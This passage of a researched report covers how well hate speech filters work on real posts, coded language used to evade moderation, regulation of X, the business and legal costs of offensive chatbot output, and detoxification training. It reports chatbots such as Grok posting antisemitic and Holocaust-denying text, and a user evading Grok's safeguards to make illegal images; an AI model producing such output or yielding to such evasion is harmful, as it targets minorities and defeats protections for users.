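Much of the fall comes from the lower base rate of hate speech in real tweets. A program that ranked posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, which is about 0.7% for the random tweets and 69% for the English *HateCheck*. A score of 9.4% on the tweets is therefore about 13 times better than chance, while 87.2% on *HateCheck* is only about a quarter better. The models did not lose most of their ability on real posts, but platforms have to moderate at the low base rate, where none of the best models reached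 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold, in any language or country.

Offensive posts that attacked no group caused many of the false positives. They were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones, and they made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in an average sample. In Arabic, English and Portuguese they outnumbered hate speech at the very top of the ranking. Confusing toxicity with hate speech would therefore lead an operator to remove many posts that were merely rude, even if it removed only the highest-scoring ones.

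Tonneau and colleagues define hate speech more broadly than most laws do, including attacks on people for their politics. Such attacks made up 66% of the hate speech in German. In most samples, political hate was overrepresented among the posts that the best model missed, and racial hate was underrepresented. The overall scores may therefore make these filters look somewhat worse at catching racism than they are.

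Existing datasets contain relatively little political hate, which may explain why the models missed it. Models performed better where the groups covered by academic datasets matched the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76), but performance had no significant relationship with the amount of labelled data. With only 12 samples, this is suggestive at best, but it could explain why Perspective did better on Indian tweets (42.9%) than on American ones (12.3%), although far more of the training data is American.

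Platforms can have people check the posts a filter flags, but the workload would be enormous. To catch more than 80% of hateful posts with the best public model, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets. For English, 10% is 5.1 million tweets a day. At 30 seconds per tweet, reviewing them would take about 5,300 people working eight-hour shifts, and only about one in 30 of the tweets they reviewed would be hateful. If moderators reviewed 1% of tweets, they would catch 20–40% of the hateful ones in most samples.

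These figures describe public models on one day, and some samples contain very little hate. The Kenyan sample has only 31 hateful tweets, so its scores are imprecise. Llama and Aya had eight billion parameters each and date from 2024, so larger and newer language models may do better. Platforms also have private classifiers, users' histories and reports from other users, which should help them find more hate with less reviewing.

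### Tests of the services that platforms buy

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues tested five services. Each service returns scores for several categories of abuse, and each customer decides which scores to act on. The researchers picked the categories closest to each dataset's definition of hate and used the highest score among them. They ran the main tests twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results.

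They also ran two experiments to find out why the services made mistakes. In one, they took neutral sentences and replaced a word for a dominant group with a word for a marginalised one. Nothing else in the sentence changed, so any change in the score had to come from that word. The other used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to a score.

On the machine-written and news-comment datasets, the services missed far more implicit abuse than open abuse. The audit also used two collections of human-written posts. HateXplain contains short, mostly explicit posts, and Social Bias Frames contains more implicit hate and stereotypes.

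| Service | Hate missed (HateXplain) | Harmless text flagged (HateXplain) | Hate missed (Social Bias Frames) | Harmless text flagged (Social Bias Frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20% | 44% | 25% | 13% |
| Google | 4% | 77% | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 61% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 9% | 41% | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective | 21% | 42% | 55% | 22% |

All five services flagged at least 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. If Amazon's service had the same error rates on a platform where 1% of posts are hateful as it did on Social Bias Frames, fewer than 6% of the posts it flagged would be hateful. It would probably flag a smaller share of harmless posts on a real platform, because harmless posts in a hate speech dataset tend to be harder to classify than ordinary conversation. The audit is therefore better evidence of which posts the services misclassify than of how often they would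 do so on a platform.

The services were most accurate on posts about women. They often missed hate against disabled people, and several missed hate against Asian and Latino people. They missed implicit hate against LGBTQ people and also flagged harmless posts about them. Google's scores for posts about Jewish people in HateXplain had an AUC of 31%, so harmless posts usually scored higher than hateful ones.

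Hartmann and colleagues also found that the services flagged too much counterspeech (replies that challenge hate speech) and too many reclaimed slurs. The random tweets provide some evidence that the problem with counterspeech extends beyond test sets. Tonneau and colleagues found that many neutral tweets with very high scores mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. One asked whether a political scientist had been the person who called Ukrainians subhuman.

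### Disagreement between moderation models

Moderation systems often judge the same text differently, so a platform's choice of vendor can decide whether a post stays up. The seven systems in the University of Pennsylvania's test, most of them built on language models, agreed more about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation than about groups defined by education, class or personal interests. The greater agreement about race is mildly reassuring for the detection of racism, although systems can also agree because they make the same mistake.

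Overall error rates do not show this disagreement. Suppose two filters each catch 90% of hate and wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts, and their mistakes are independent. On the million posts from the earlier example, they would disagree about 1,800 hateful posts and 94,050 harmless ones. If a platform replaced one filter with the other, its published error rates would stay the same, but it would reverse its decision on almost 96,000 posts.

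Disagreement between filters can also help a platform avoid wrongly flagging posts. If the platform acted only when both filters flagged a post, it would catch 8,100 hateful posts and wrongly flag 2,475 harmless ones, and precision would rise from 15% to 77%. The gain would be smaller with real filters, because they often share training data and weaknesses. If both mistake reclaimed slurs for abuse, for example, the second filter will not protect the people who use those slurs.

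### Coded spellings and coded terms

People on live platforms also change the wording of abuse, as researchers did in the laboratory tests. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, studied a campaign in which racist users replaced the names of ethnic groups with the names of technology companies and products to evade platform rules and automatic detection, including the technology behind Perspective. Platforms could not ban the substitutes because they were ordinary words that looked odd only in context. The researchers used these words to find accounts posting such messages and study their behavior.

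Other users disguise words because they expect a platform to remove harmless posts. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about "algospeak", the altered or invented words people use to get past automatic moderation. A common example is a misspelling of "lesbian". The creators described TikTok's moderation as inaccurate, random and biased against marginalised communities. They tried to predict how the system would handle their videos, and used algospeak to avoid removals they considered unjustified while making sure their audience could still find them.

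Interviews with 19 people can show why some users do this, but not how common it is or whether TikTok would have removed the videos. The study of racist code recorded what people posted, so their motives had to be inferred from context. Neither study measured what share of abusive posts are disguised.

A platform that bans a new coded spelling may stop some abuse, but it will also punish people who adopted the spelling because an earlier filter wrongly flagged them. Fewer false positives would remove these people's reason to use code and make the remaining disguised words a better sign of abuse. Filters also need regular retraining because the codes change. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language justified its updates.

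Coded language probably also lowers estimates such as *HateDay*'s 0.7%, because an annotator who does not know a code will label the post as neutral.

### Hate speech on X since 2022

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, five weeks after the day that *HateDay* sampled. In *X under Musk's Leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) tracked English-language hate speech on the platform from the start of 2022 until June 2023. They found that the weekly rate was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and stayed high until at least May 2023. Racist, homophobic and transphobic posts all increased, and likes on hateful posts doubled.

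The rise in hate speech on X began just before the purchase, and Hickey and colleagues could not attribute it to any particular policy. They searched for posts containing known hate terms, which catches open abuse better than implicit or coded hate. Their results end in mid-2023, so they cannot be used to judge X today.

A second random sample could provide a more direct comparison. At *HateDay*'s English rate of 0.4%, a sample of 20,000 tweets would contain about 80 hateful ones. A 50% rise would bring that to 120, a difference unlikely to occur by chance. But X ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, which makes such a sample much harder to collect.

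Most recently, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), announced in May that it had evidence of illegal hate speech persisting on some of the largest social media sites. Part of the evidence came from organisations that monitor antisemitism and anti-Muslim hatred. Some groups had reported material to X and could not tell whether the company had received their reports or acted on them.

Ofcom accepted X's commitment to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, measured over three months, and at least 85% of it within 48 hours. These targets apply only to posts that people report through X's tool for illegal content in the UK. X also committed to consult experts on its reporting system and to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

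On 14 October Ofcom (2026) published an update on X's first quarterly report. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that X had met the targets for speed, but that Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X removed illegal hate and terrorist content. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reported that Ofcom planned to check X's figures with its own tests and had received mixed feedback on whether X was keeping up its work with outside experts.

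X can meet the targets without removing more hate, because they measure how quickly it reviews a report and not whether it makes the right decision. They also leave room for long delays. If X reviewed 85% of reports in six hours, it could take more than five days on average over the rest and still meet both targets:

(24 − 0.85 × 6) ÷ 0.15 = 126 hours

Nor do the targets cover hateful posts that nobody reports, and those are the posts for which a platform depends most on its filters.

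Ofcom raised concerns but did not rule that X broke the law. In January, it had opened a separate investigation into X after people used Grok to create sexualised images. On the day of the update, it narrowed that investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on reporting and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom had not yet decided whether X had met those duties.

### What outside audits cannot see

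A researcher can buy the same moderation service a platform uses and still not know the platform's score threshold or what happens to a post above it. The platform may delete the post, stop recommending it, restrict it by age or country, or send it to a moderator. Some platforms have human moderators review only the posts that score close to the threshold and let software decide the rest.

Human review can greatly increase the share of removals that are correct. Suppose that moderators check all 58,500 flagged posts in the earlier example, correctly restore 90% of the harmless ones and mistakenly restore 5% of the hateful ones. The platform then removes 8,550 hateful posts and 4,950 harmless ones, so 63% of its removals are correct. An outsider who tested only the filter would put the figure at 15%. The 63% estimate could be too high if tired moderators simply approve whatever the software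 recommends.

Audits can also miss posts that the platform has already removed. If researchers find that 0.4% of the posts on a platform are hateful, the platform may have removed no hate, or users may have posted twice as much and the platform removed half. *HateDay* largely avoids this problem because its archive saved tweets about ten minutes after they appeared, when Twitter had had little time to remove them. For the same reason, it cannot show how well Twitter moderated them afterwards.

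Outsiders also rarely know how many people saw a hateful post. A post viewed a million times before its removal does more damage than a hundred that nobody reads, but a count of posts gives the hundred more weight. Tonneau and colleagues consider views the more relevant measure of harm but had no view data for the day they studied.

In February 2026, Ofcom demanded much of this missing information from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). All three companies challenged the demand in court. X called it the most burdensome it had received from any regulator. Meta argued that the demand had no clearly defined purpose, and TikTok argued that Ofcom had bypassed a separate monitoring procedure with its own safeguards.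 Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new rules were working, and that it had already narrowed its request.

Meta, TikTok and X lost their High Court challenge to Ofcom's data demands on 30 October, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the court ruled the companies had failed to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome. The ruling gives Ofcom a way to examine how the companies' filters work, but independent researchers will be able to check the figures only if Ofcom or the companies publish them.

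## What offensive output costs a business

When a company's software publishes racist text, or its filter lets such text through, the company may have to withdraw and repair the product, customers and advertisers may leave, its share price may fall, and regulators or courts may penalise it. Investors sell shares partly because they expect lost sales and fines, so adding the fall in the company's value to those later losses would count them twice.

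### Withdrawn products and repairs

The most visible loss to a business is the use of its product, and how long that lasts depends largely on where the fault lies. Epic fixed its Darth Vader character within hours, probably by changing something outside the model, and Grok's public account came back four days after its worst antisemitic posts. Scatter Lab, whose problem lay at least partly in its training data, took about 21 months to relaunch Lee Luda, in October 2022. Microsoft never brought Tay back, and released a different chatbot, Zo, at the end of 2016.

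A withdrawal can also waste money the company has already spent. Coca-Cola launched #MakeItHappy with a commercial during the Super Bowl, one of the most expensive advertising slots on American television, and suspended the automated feature three days later. Outsiders usually can't calculate the cost of a shutdown like this, because companies seldom publish what a repair cost or what the product would have earned.

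### Customers

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how people react to a brand whose mistake has caused harm. People reacted less negatively to the brand when an algorithm had made the mistake than when a person had. They thought the algorithm was less able to plan and act on its own, so they held it less responsible for the harm.

This advantage shrank when the algorithm had human features, used machine learning, or did a task that was subjective or involved interacting with customers. Most chatbots fit that description. Lee Luda, for example, had a human persona and existed only to hold conversations. The experiments therefore give a company little reason to expect customers to excuse a racist chatbot because it is a machine.

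Research on discrimination points to a similar limit. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues presented participants with cases of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the organisation responsible, because they did not think the algorithm had a prejudiced motive. Unlike a hiring algorithm, a racist chatbot puts the prejudice into words, so readers may find it easier to see a motive or to attribute one to the company, especially if the company had instructed the chatbot to ignore whether its output might offend.

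A human persona can also make an ordinary service failure worse. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) found that customers who were already angry when they contacted a chatbot were less satisfied, and thought less of the company, if the chatbot seemed human, because they expected more from it. The study did not involve offensive language, but customers may judge a company more harshly for a chatbot's failure if the company gave it a name and a personality to make it more appealing.

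Some of the damage may fall on competitors. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung told people about mistakes in public services, such as the allocation of benefits. Participants were more likely to infer from one algorithm's failure that other algorithms would fail than to draw the same conclusion about officials. If people treat commercial chatbots the same way, a company whose chatbot insults customers bears only part of the damage, so it has less reason to prevent the failure than the industry as a whole does.

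These experiments measure reactions soon after people hear about a failure, mostly in invented situations. They do not show how many customers leave or how soon they return. In a real case, two large US government buyers responded differently after xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts. The Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million within a week of the posts. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, had dropped Grok from a planned deal after the posts. The agency reached an agreement with xAI in September, so the posts apparently delayed that deal by weeks.

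### Advertisers

A platform that fails to remove hateful posts can harm the companies whose advertisements appear beside them. The closest good experiment concerns misinformation rather than hate. In *Companies Inadvertently Fund Online Misinformation Despite Consumer Backlash* (2024), Ahmad, Sen and colleagues told consumers which companies had advertised on websites that published misinformation, and some consumers then turned away from those companies. The researchers also surveyed managers. Most strongly wanted to keep their company's advertisements off such sites but did not know that they appeared there.

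Consumers might react more strongly to an advertisement beside a racist post, because the offence is obvious at a glance. But participants in the experiment were told about the placement, and many people scrolling past an advertisement would not connect it with the post above. Advertisers also can't leave over placements their managers don't know about, so this cost depends partly on journalists and campaigners who look for bad placements.

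Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 led to the best-known withdrawal of advertisers from a platform. In July 2023 he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Hate speech rose over the same period, but many advertisers had other reasons to leave. General Motors, which competes with Musk's car company, Tesla, paused its advertising the day after the purchase, before he had changed much. Eli Lilly stopped advertising after an impostor with a paid verification badge announced that the company's insulin was free. Musk had also dismissed about half of Twitter's staff, including people who dealt with advertisers.

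Advertisers' withdrawals from X in November 2023 had a clearer link to antisemitism. On 15 November Musk endorsed a post that accused Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people. The next day Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, published screenshots of well-known brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. IBM suspended its advertising that day, citing the placement, and Apple, Disney and several other companies soon followed. Lionsgate, a film studio, blamed Musk's post. X could lose up to $75 million by the end of the year, according to internal documents seen by the *New York Times* at the time.

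Only the placement of the advertisements involved a failure of moderation. Even a perfect toxicity filter would have done little to keep advertisers if X's owner endorsed the same ideas himself. The two events happened a day apart, so outsiders cannot separate their effects on companies that gave no reason. X also sued Media Matters, alleging that it had manipulated what its test accounts saw to produce the pairings.

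Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, write that there is no good causal evidence on how strongly advertisers react to toxicity, and suspect the reaction may be small. They point to the average price of a thousand advertising views on X, which fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024.

Prices alone can't settle the question. A platform's advertising revenue is:

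revenue = advertisements shown × price per thousand ÷ 1,000

If X showed far fewer advertisements in 2024, its revenue could have stayed low even as their price recovered. Some companies may also have returned for reasons unrelated to moderation, such as avoiding a lawsuit. In August 2024, X sued a group of advertisers over what it called an illegal boycott.

### What platforms lose by hiding toxic posts

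Hiding toxic posts can also cost a platform money. In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 social media users in the United States, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments from 391 randomly chosen users, who were not told.

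The extension scored text with Detoxify, the open alternative to Perspective, and hid everything that scored above 0.3. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies that these users would have seen, and the average toxicity score of the text they saw was 73% lower than in the control group. The table gives the main effects from the January 2025 version.

| Outcome | Change per day | Relative change |
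|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes | −9% |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −2.3 | −27% |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −0.5 | −6% |
| Time on 38 other websites, such as Reddit | +1.8 minutes | +22% |
| Toxicity of users' own text on Facebook | | −30% |
| Toxicity of users' own text on Twitter | | −25% |

In the latest version, revised in May 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues again report that hiding toxic text led people to spend less time, consume less content and see fewer advertisements, and that people moved to other platforms.

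The researchers estimated that the two platforms with advertising data lost about $440 in revenue over the six weeks. That is only about 59 cents for each of the 742 participants, but across 100 million similar users it would come to $59 million. For Facebook to earn as much from 27% fewer advertisements, its price would have to rise by 37%:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.27) ≈ 1.37

On Twitter, a rise of about 6% would have been enough. The calculation assumes that the platform makes no other changes. A platform that hid toxic posts itself could replace them with posts chosen to hold people's attention, but the extension could only work with posts the platform had already sent. The platforms' algorithms did not respond to the hidden posts, according to a summary by one of the researchers, published in ProMarket.

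The researchers found that the extension barely changed the mix of topics, which suggests that it did not reduce engagement merely by disturbing the feed's ranking. They also tested the effect of toxicity separately in a survey of 4,120 people. Respondents who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments (a relative increase of 18%), although they earned nothing extra for doing so. Curiosity about toxic posts therefore appears to explain at least some of the extra engagement.

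Survey respondents also found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, but a profane post more entertaining. There was some evidence that they wanted more money to read posts like the hateful one again, but no sign of this for the profane one. People can therefore click on content that makes a platform less pleasant for them, so high engagement does not prove that they are happy with it.

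The experiment probably exaggerates what a platform would lose by removing only racism or other hate speech. The extension hid 7% of all text, most of which was probably rude and not hateful. In *HateDay*'s random sample from September 2022, soon after the experiment ended, only 0.4% of English tweets were hateful, so removing those alone would change a feed far less. The experiment did not test that policy, though, and its participants were heavy desktop users, who may react differently from people on phones.

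A much larger experiment suggests that engagement and safety also conflict outside this group. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, ran a randomised trial with 8 million users of an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, replacing the usual ranking with randomly chosen posts. Kalra focused on hateful content about minorities and also found a trade-off. But ranking affects everything in a feed, so this trial can't show how much of the effect on engagement came from hate.

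Filtering may not make users feel better either. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, in which hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers had expected that it might improve mental health. Hiding a similar share of harmless posts had no such effect. Their main explanation is loneliness, since some hidden posts came from people the users knew or from their own political side. They do not conclude that platforms should leave hate speech alone, and cite evidence that reducing it can also reduce hate crime.

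If people spend an extra ten minutes provoking a shop's chatbot into writing slurs, the shop pays for the computing and sells nothing more. The slurs also appear under the shop's own name, so it can't blame them on a stranger. Coca-Cola and Epic therefore had good reason to stop their software quickly, whereas a platform that sells advertising has to weigh complaints and lost advertisers against the attention that toxic posts attract.

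Grok is in both positions, since it writes text under its own name and posts it on a platform that sells advertising. Any one scandal brings in very little revenue. In November 2025, a post in which Grok denied the purpose of the gas chambers at Auschwitz drew about a million views. If every view had come with one advertisement at X's average price for 2024, the post would have earned about $2,230. A reputation for provocative answers might attract many more users over time, but the experiments on hiding other people's posts did not measure that.

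### Share prices

A fall in a company's share price after a scandal may have nothing to do with the scandal, because the whole market may have fallen that day. An event study tries to remove such influences. Researchers first measure how the share normally moves with the market, usually over several months before the news, and use that to calculate the return they would have expected:

expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

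abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here *a* is the share's usual return when the market does not move, and *b* is how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.2. If the market falls by 1% on the day of the news, the expected return is −1.2%. If the share actually falls by 4%, the abnormal return is −2.8%. If the next day's abnormal return is +0.5%, the cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −2.3%, a loss of $2.3 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

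Single events are hard to measure this way because share prices move for many reasons. If the standard deviation of a company's daily abnormal return is 1.5 percentage points, the news has to move the price by about 3% before researchers can distinguish its effect from noise. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is $90 billion, so this method would not detect a chatbot scandal that cost the company $1 billion.

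Averaging many events reduces the noise. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, did this for 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. If the daily variation were the same and the events were independent, a sample of 120 could detect an average effect of about 0.3%. They found that the failures reduced the companies' value, by a larger percentage at small companies and in more recent years.

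Song and colleagues also compared types of failure and found that accuracy failures affected share prices most, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. They did not isolate offensive text, and a racist reply could count as a failure of safety or of fairness, the type with the smallest effect. The differences between types are less certain than the overall result because each type averages only 30 events.

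*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports that five American banks and financial companies had an average short-term cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% around AI incidents. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

An average over five companies can depend almost entirely on one of them. If four had lost 5% and the fifth 85.2%, the average would also be −21.04%. Large banks rarely lose a fifth of their value within days unless something else is badly wrong, and an event study wrongly counts losses from other bad news about the same company as part of the incident's effect. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow. The incidents may have contributed to this, but companies already in trouble may also make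 more mistakes or recover less easily from them. The study also does not isolate offensive text, and incidents at banks can involve lending or fraud detection, where a mistake costs money directly.

The best-known cases are poorly suited to this method. Scatter Lab was a startup, and xAI was privately owned when Grok praised Hitler, so neither had a share price to study. Microsoft and Coca-Cola had one, but Tay and #MakeItHappy were a tiny part of each company's business.

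### Legal powers, investigations and penalties

The largest sums in news coverage of Grok are maximum fines. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to stop working with a site, or internet providers to block it (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

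In March 2026, Grok generated racist posts about football. The UK government called them "sickening and irresponsible" and warned that AI services, including chatbots, must prevent illegal content under the Online Safety Act (Gülen, 2026, *UK government warns X after Grok generates racist football posts*). Ofcom knew about the posts. The government's statement was a warning, not a finding that anyone had broken the law.

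The government's description of the law was also broader than Ofcom's. In February, Ofcom had explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it can't produce pornography. A shop's chatbot that answers privately from the shop's own product information could therefore write racist text without breaching the Act. Grok's replies on X are different because other users can read them. But the Act's main duties to protect adults concern illegal content, and a racist reply on X might still be lawful.

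Ofcom's open investigation into X began with sexualised images, not racist text. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and give the company a chance to respond before it can make a final decision and impose a fine.

The fines Ofcom has imposed on smaller companies are far below the maximum for X. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA?* describes the fifth fine under the Act, £800,000 on Kick Online Entertainment for failings in its age checks. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a request for information. None of these fines concerned hateful text.

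Even a fine may cost a foreign company nothing if it refuses to pay. In an October letter to a parliamentary committee, *Online Safety Act*, Ofcom's director for online safety wrote that recovering money from overseas sites with no assets in the UK can be particularly difficult (Griffiths, 2026). Ofcom can't get a site blocked just for not paying if the site has since complied with the law or shut out British users. These limits protect obscure websites more than X, which has more to lose in the UK.

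The European Union's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a platform's worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission issued the first fine under the law in December 2025, charging X €120 million after a two-year investigation. The Commission had found that X's blue verification badges were deceptive and could expose users to scams (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). X challenged the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US government asked to support its case. By then the EU had accepted X's proposed remedies (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). The fine is good evidence that the EU will penalise X, but it does not show that racist text has cost X anything under this law.

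In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X, over Grok's sexualised images. It had not reached a decision when Vergnolle (2026) discussed the case on 3 December in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, but X's first three reports did not mention Grok. Vergnolle argues that they should have, because Grok is part of X's service or a closely related system. If the Commission agrees, X would also have to assess the risk that Grok writes illegal hate speech. Vergnolle doubts that regulators who fail to act over child abuse images would do better with more contested material.

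Some European countries criminalize particular statements. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France, according to PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices*. In November 2025 Paris prosecutors added Grok's statements about Auschwitz to an existing investigation of X. Grok had written in French that the gas chambers were designed for disinfection, not mass murder. The post appeared on a Monday and was still visible on Wednesday evening, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. DW reported that Grok later wrote that the post was wrong and had been deleted.

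French investigators searched X's Paris offices in February 2026, and Musk did not appear when they summoned him for questioning in April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, which is not a conviction, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had earlier called the investigation politically motivated. The case had already taken up X's lawyers' time. It also covers the alleged manipulation of X's algorithms, sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, so it might be unclear how much the Holocaust text contributed to any penalty.

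Turkey acted much faster. On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts because they insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. Prosecutors also opened an investigation. The order restricted Grok's output within days, but a filter built to stop racism would not have prevented it, because it was based on laws that protect a head of state and religion from insult.

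| Place | Action | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Fine on Scatter Lab, April 2021 | Use of private data in Lee Luda and other products | 103.3 million won |
| Turkey | Court order, July 2025 | Insults to the president, Atatürk and religion | Some Grok posts blocked |
| France | Criminal investigation, extended to Grok in November 2025 | Holocaust denial, algorithms and sexual images | With investigating judges in May 2026 |
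| EU | Fine on X, December 2025 | Deceptive verification badges | €120 million, under challenge |
| EU | Investigation of X, January 2026 | Grok's sexualised images | Undecided in early December 2026 |
| UK | Investigation of X, January 2026 | Grok's sexualised images | Still open in October 2026 |
| UK | Government warning, March 2026 | Racist and football-related posts by Grok | No penalty announced with the warning |

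Neither fine in the table was for racist text. Scatter Lab's was the more closely related to it, because the chat logs that caused the company's privacy problem were probably also a source of Lee Luda's abusive output. The fine was roughly $92,000, probably less than the company lost by keeping its chatbot off the market for 21 months.

### Who is liable in the United States

The First Amendment prevents American authorities from punishing most racist text, with narrow exceptions such as true threats and incitement to imminent violence. A person who sues over a chatbot's words therefore needs a claim such as defamation or unlawful discrimination. Defamation usually requires a false statement about an identifiable person. An antisemitic remark about Jews in general would rarely qualify, but a false accusation against a named Jewish executive might. A company whose chatbot gave customers worse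 service because of their race could face a discrimination claim even if every reply was polite.

Liability also depends on who wrote the text. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law of 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It therefore usually protects a platform whose filter misses a user's racist post. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as one of its providers, so a company whose language model wrote a reply would struggle to argue that only the user had provided it.

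The argument would be strongest when software repeats users' words, as Coca-Cola's did, or copies text from people's profiles, as Grok did. It would be weaker when a user asks for abuse in general terms and the model supplies the wording, and weakest when the company's instructions helped to produce the abuse. If a brand uses another company's model, as Epic used Google's, an injured person might sue both, and the companies' contract would affect which of them ultimately pays.

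One early case shows that a company can win a defamation suit without Section 230. In 2025 a Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law and rejected a claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, the journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the answer had harmed him. Harm would be easier to show if a chatbot posted a false accusation publicly to thousands of readers.

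In November 2026 two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's images, alleging that the companies had built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity (Associated Press, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). That allegation concerns the product's design as well as individual images. A plaintiff could similarly argue that a company had designed a chatbot to be offensive, but would still have to show that the text was unlawful, which is much harder for racist opinions than for sexual images of children.

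xAI has tried to place responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a person whom it accused of getting around Grok's safeguards to make illegal images. An article on the French site Developpez, *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, interprets the suit as an attempt to present xAI as the neutral supplier of a tool, so that users would bear the blame in later cases. That defence is more plausible when a user has worked to defeat a safeguard. It would be difficult to use for the antisemitic posts of July 2025, which xAI itself attributed to instructions that its own software had given Grok.

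## Trials of measures that make language models less toxic

A developer can make a language model less toxic by changing its training data, training it further to give better answers, or steering it while it writes. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on small models that only continue a text, such as GPT-2, because they can retrain these models with little computing power and examine their internals. The results show how each method works and what drawbacks it has, but, like the benchmark scores of 2020, they are a poor guide to current chatbots.

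### Filtering the training data

Toxic training text makes a model's output more toxic, so one remedy is to remove it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective to score documents from C4, a large public collection of web pages. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a model on the rest. The model had 1.4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

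The table gives the model's toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, which is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, and its loss on ordinary web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Documents removed | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, harmless prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
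| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.37 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.42 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.48 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.66 |

Before filtering, only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training data. At least 96% of the documents that the mildest filter removed, and more than 99% of those that the strictest removed, therefore scored below 0.5, so most of the deleted text was probably harmless.

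Losing so much text made the model worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, it did slightly worse on web text than an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. But human raters found its short samples about as grammatical and easy to understand as before.

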